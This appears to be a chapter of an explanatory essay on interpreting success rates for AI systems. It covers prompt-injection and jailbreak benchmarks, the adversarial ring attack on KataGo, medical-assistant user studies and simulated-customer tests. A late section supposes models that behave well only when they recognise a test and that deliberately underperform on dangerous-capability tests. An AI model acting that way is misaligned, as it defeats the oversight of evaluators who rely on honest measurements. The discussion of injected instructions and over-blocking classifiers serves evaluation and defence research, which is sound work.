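A company that tested only what its own users type would have seen a rate about a fifth of that for planted text. The gap was wider in OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks that arrived through chat and on 3.77 per cent of those in outside material. The chat attacks came from OpenAI's automated attacker, and the two sets may differ in strength.

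Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One try broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and ten tries broke nearly all of them for most models. These attacks had already worked on some model, so the rates apply to someone with a collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would do worse.

More capable models were not consistently safer. Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped one of Anthropic's models slightly and made a negligible difference to one of OpenAI's.

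### What developers report now

Since then, some developers have started publishing success rates for repeated attempts, which are much more informative than a single rate. The table combines results from successive benchmarks by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the large contest. A dash means the source gives no figure for that number of attempts.

| Model | Date of results | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
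|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | – | 20.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | – | – | 9.2% | – |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the July figures from a passage reprinted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September figures from Anthropic's system card. The attacks changed between dates, so only rows with the same date are comparable.

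The row for Opus 4.5 shows that attempts are not independent. If each had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 99 per cent of the time, compared with the measured 63 per cent. Attacks must have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others, so an attacker who can choose the scenario will do better than the average.

Opus 5 appears twice, and its attack success rate after 15 attempts more than doubled in two months. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had changed the set-up so that a classifier could send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new attacks are the likelier cause, because the success rate for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was no higher when the older model answered. The same model can therefore look twice as safe when tested with an older collection of attacks.

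Fable 5.1's rate is far below that of most rivals, which were between 24 and 53 per cent after 15 attempts, but it comes from a static test. The benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. They come from a contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in that contest, and 8,648, or about 3 per cent, succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody had adapted these attacks to Fable 5.1.

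The 0.1 per cent figure also rests on only five successes in about 7,100 attempts, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

Anthropic acknowledges that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security and also tests with an automated attacker that adapts. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. These rates mean very different things depending on whether they are shares of attempts or of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.41 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 56 per cent.

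Attack success depends as much on the task as on the number of attempts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent after one attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200, or 57.1 per cent after 200 with extra safeguards. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable on graphical tasks, where the rate was 4.1 per cent after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and zero in other uses of tools.

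### Defences that held up

The defences that have held up best against prompt injection limit what injected text can do instead of trying to recognise it. In a "plan-then-execute" design, such as CaMeL, the agent decides on its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

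This protection comes from the design, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, but it covers only some tasks. An agent that has to read a message to find out what to do next can't plan everything in advance. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on such tasks, where the protection is weakest.

Layers of safeguards also make attacks much harder. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 per cent beat the introductory challenge, which had a simple safeguard, but only about 34 per cent beat the final one, which had several. Stopping two-thirds of skilled attackers is valuable for a bank, but it may be much less useful for protecting information that could help somebody build a weapon, because one of the roughly 70 players who got through could publish the answer.

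Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests have a better record. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing, by Anthropic's staff and by outsiders competing for bounties, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. This result is like a certificate of zero successes, but it is based on far more testing than the 56 hours that iBeta allows for its most difficult fakes. It doesn't rule out a method that works on one request, or one that takes longer to find.

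Independent testing of the same model found a similar pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks adapted over several rounds, so a test using only fixed tricks would have missed them.

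The safeguards also inconvenience honest users. Fable 5's classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and Anthropic admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, a large share of the earlier blocks affected people who meant no harm, and a buyer who compared the two versions only on resistance to attack would have missed the improvement.

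### Where biometric testing is a poor guide

A fake finger has to reproduce a particular person's ridges, because it must get past a matcher as well as a liveness detector. A jailbreak can use any wording that produces the forbidden result. This gives the attacker a large set of possible inputs that no tester thought of, much like the inputs a badly trained classifier wrongly accepts. The attacker also doesn't need to obtain anything from the victim first, such as a fingerprint.

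The argument that attacks are rare because each one costs money is weaker for AI agents, because one attack can be used against many of them. A $3,000 silicone mask opens one person's account, but Anthropic points out that the same malicious email could go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. As with injected video, the average success rate may be low even if one wording works every time.

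Attacks on AI systems are also easier to rehearse. A thief can practise on the same model of phone, but has to buy one and make physical fakes. Someone attacking an AI system can run thousands of trials on a downloaded model, with no account limits, and use only the texts that work. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often carried over from one model to another, especially between models from the same developer, and that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, since real attackers don't know the exact set-up they face and repeated attempts may give them away. That is probably right for a company's private agent, but much less so for a popular product that anyone can subscribe to and study.

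Testers also have more trouble deciding whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. A phone either unlocks or stays locked, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Developers often leave that judgement to another AI model, which can make mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, without beating the defence in any useful sense. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

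A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can watch for new attacks and change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a phone company can't replace the fingerprint sensors in millions of phones when somebody publishes a new recipe for fake fingers. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company adjusted what the models refuse after tests found them easier to jailbreak. Developers who publish their models for download can't update the copies that other people run.

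Central updates also make published attack success rates go out of date sooner. A fix can stop a known attack overnight, and a new version can be weaker than the last, as OpenAI found. Because a six-month-old result may describe a version that has since been replaced, an attack success rate needs a date and a version number, much as iBeta's letters specify the exact release and phone they cover.

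## Reading the success rates reported for AI agents and game-playing systems

Developers publish attack success rates for only some of their systems. More often, a buyer sees an ordinary success rate, such as the share of games a program wins or customer requests an agent completes. The rate in actual use may be lower because an opponent searches for the system's weaknesses, honest users behave differently from the people in the test, or the system acts differently when its inputs resemble a test.

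### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. For each move, a neural network suggests candidates and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo needs very few to outplay any human.

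KataGo's ordinary win rate is not a fair measure of its security. Its opponents, including its own copies, all wanted to win, but they tried to do so by playing well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only aim was to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It needed to query the network but not to see its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

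Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power KataGo had used. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired program. This attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of its own groups, then captures the whole ring. The table gives the new attacker's results against KataGo without the added rule.

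| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The success rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Even so, the extra search clearly did not remove the weakness.

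The attacker can beat KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. A single rating scale can't represent this. KataGo's own estimates also gave little warning. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the attacker captured the ring.

Game theorists have a separate measure for this kind of weakness, called exploitability:

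$$\mathrm{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\,u(\sigma,\pi)-u^{*}$$

Here *u*(σ, π) is the average result that an opponent σ gets against the player π, and *u*\* is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. An ordinary win rate averages over opponents, while exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against π, much as the wolf attack probability depends on the most successful input. Nobody can try every opponent in Go, so a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

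One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Beating KataGo by playing well is much harder than beating it with the trick. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, after months of study. Many experts had thought that a single win would be a success, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently even with that advantage. Somebody who knew the trick could give an earlier version a nine-stone head start and still win.

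### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. A tester who reran the published attack would have reported that the problem was fixed. Wang and colleagues resumed the attacker's training against the updated program. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

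Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the updated KataGo. Finally, they built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. The table shows how newly trained attackers did. The figure for 65,536 visits in the second row comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

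| Program | Attack | Search per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
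| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from capturing one stone back.

The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, where the original program had lost 97 per cent. But the attacker from the last round won about 40 per cent, even when the program searched sixteen times as much. A tester with only one of these attackers could have judged the program nearly safe or badly broken, depending on which one it was.

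A beginner can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, but KataGo doesn't learn it as easily, even though the attacker can only make legal moves. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings can differ in size, in the groups inside them and in the room each side has left, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Rings are also rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. KataGo therefore trains on very few of these positions, much as Zhao and colleagues' classifiers had no examples from some parts of the input space.

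The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, so the table has no win rate for today's version, which may be harder to trap. Shin's match doesn't show whether it is, because he won the deciding game by playing for territory.

Other game programs have similar weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of programs that play a two-player fighting game. For each program, an opponent trained against it learned to win more than half the time. Human players could also win fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing their low kicks.

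### Patients who leave things out

Opponents of the Go program KataGo benefit when it blunders, whereas patients don't benefit from bad medical advice. A medical assistant's reported success rate can still be far too high, because patients may unintentionally give it poor input, just as people sometimes place a finger badly on a fingerprint reader and are rejected.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some could consult one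 of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their normal sources at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each answer or conversation included at least one condition on the doctors' list, averaged over the three models.

| Who named the condition | Share of cases |
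|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at any point in a conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant, in the final answer after using a model | under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the cases failed because the model never received the relevant facts or never interpreted them correctly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in just seven of these. More cases failed afterwards, when the model had mentioned a relevant condition and the participant left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

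Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. If a third of the model users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

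Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the list, and participants named only 1.33 on average, so a model that named more had a better chance of being scored correct. The scoring can't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions before giving advice. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would help real users. Their results give some reason for doubt, since a model's score on medical exam questions about a condition barely predicted how well its users did on that condition. In several cases the model scored above 80 per cent on the questions, while its users scored below 20 per cent.

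### Simulated customers

Testing with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this, their simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the real participants. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were also unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios, so they didn't show which scenarios would cause trouble.

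Simulated users are standard in tests of customer-service agents. The best-known test, τ-bench, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a model plays a customer with a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. It writes each message based on that goal and the conversation so far. The agent replies, or uses its tools to look up and change records within the company's rules. When the customer model ends the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state the correct actions would have produced, and the task counts as a success only if the two are identical.

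These customers are polite, patient and clear. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated more difficult ones. Some ask for services the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection. Some chat about unrelated topics and complain if the agent ignores them. Others get angry at delays, or send fragments like "Book train, 2". The researchers reran any conversation in which the customer didn't eventually supply all the necessary information, so the drops in the table come from the customers' behavior, not from missing information. The figures are success rates on 89 booking tasks from an older collection, MultiWOZ.

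| Agent's model | Cooperative | Asks for the unavailable | Goes off topic | Impatient | Sends fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235b | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |

Chatty customers lowered the success rate most, by an average of 29 per cent of its original value across five models and both sets of tasks. Agents apologised more to angry customers, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed per task. When customers sent fragments, agents more often invented details for the booking system instead of checking its documentation.

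GPT-4.1-mini looks almost unaffected, but its success rate fell from 92.7 to 76.1 per cent when customers combined two kinds of behaviour, going off topic and sending fragments.

A company can make the problem worse by training its agent only on cooperative customers. Shim and colleagues trained a small model this way, and it succeeded with 91.6 per cent of cooperative customers but only 61.2 per cent of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training raised the second figure to 85.7 per cent without lowering the first.

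These customers are still simulations, though nine human judges preferred them to a simpler version about 70 per cent of the time. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 real people and kept the agent and the scoring the same. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, tried something else instead of objecting.

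Zhou and colleagues also measured how far each simulator's success rates were from people's on tasks of similar difficulty. The average gap was 8.1 points between two groups of people, and ranged from 9.6 to 22 points for the 16 simulators they describe in detail. The best simulator was therefore nearly as good a guide as a second group of people. The worst was a model trained to behave like a human. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so simulators may not improve as models become more capable.

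A developer could raise an agent's reported success rate without changing the agent, by choosing a different model to simulate the customer. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

The researchers picked 18 shop tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so that simulated customers succeeded 50 per cent of the time on average. Real customers in the United States succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. The two averages were close because larger errors partly cancelled out. On tasks where the simulated customers always failed, people succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time, and on tasks where the simulated customers succeeded 60 per cent of the time, people succeeded 39 per cent of the time. Chance probably explains some of the first gap. The researchers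 identified the hardest tasks as those that failed in five runs out of five, and a task that succeeds three times in ten has a 17 per cent chance of doing that.

The agent's success rate also varied with the user's dialect. It succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. A single success rate does not show such differences, just as an average false match rate does not show which users are easiest to impersonate.

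Researchers have started to test the user simulators themselves. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists several such projects, including CUE, which checks whether simulated users succeed and fail in the same places as real ones. Until a simulator has passed such a check, success rates measured with it are best used only to compare versions of an agent tested on that same simulator.

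### Systems that suspect a test

Unlike a fingerprint reader, a language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because a test scenario can look contrived and the model can take that into account. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often cover this. Anthropic's, for instance, report that Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test.

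Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test scenarios as tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 4 per cent of the time when it treats a situation as real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.4 per cent, a tenth of the rate in use. Running more scenarios of the same kind will make this estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 4 per cent.

Testers can compare the scenarios in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't, but this helps only partly, since a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A model may also mistake a real situation for an exercise and do something it would otherwise have refused to do. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, it will look less capable than it is.

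An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters most when the test measures its conduct, such as whether it stays within its permissions, and much less when the test counts completed tasks that the agent has no reason to do badly.

### When an ordinary success rate is enough

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the finished work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

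The client in this test wants the work done, so nobody gains if the agent fails. An attack test would add little to the average success rate, which is the right number for a client whose projects resemble those in the index. A client who gives vaguer instructions may get worse results, as Bean and colleagues' patients did. The average also doesn't cover cases where an outsider plants instructions in the project's files.

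Extra tries help this client, whereas extra tries at unlocking a phone help a thief. If two runs were independent and the client could recognise good work, the chance of at least one good result would rise from 41 to about 66 per cent.

Whether an ordinary success rate is enough therefore depends on who gains when the system fails, whether that person can choose the input, and whether they can retry. The table applies these questions to five cases.

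| System | Who gains if it fails? | Can they choose the input? | Can they retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint lock | A thief | Yes, with a fake | Until the phone asks for the PIN |
| KataGo in a match | The opponent | Yes, any legal move | Yes, on a private copy |
| Weather forecast | Perhaps a trader | No | No |
| Customer-service agent | A dishonest customer | Yes | Usually, in a new conversation |
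| Freelance work by an agent | Normally nobody | – | – |

A weather forecaster's ordinary record is a fair guide even if a trader could profit from a wrong forecast, because the trader can't change the weather. If an attacker can choose the input but gets only one try, the relevant figure is how often a prepared attacker succeeds on the first attempt. If the attacker can retry, it is the success rate over as many attempts as they can make, including practice on a copy. KataGo's opponents, for example, can download it and practice for months before a match.

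The customer-service agent is the case most likely to mislead a buyer. The customers in Shim and colleagues' test ramble, lose their temper and ask for the impossible, but they don't lie. Neither the cooperative nor the "non-collaborative" version of the test includes a customer who invents a story to get a refund. A company could truthfully say that it had tested its agent on difficult customers without knowing how often the agent pays out on false claims.

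Putting the same system to a new use can also give people a reason to mislead it. The patients in Bean and colleagues' study had no reason to mislead the models. If a health service let such an assistant issue sick notes, some patients would have a reason, and they could reword their symptoms until they got a note.
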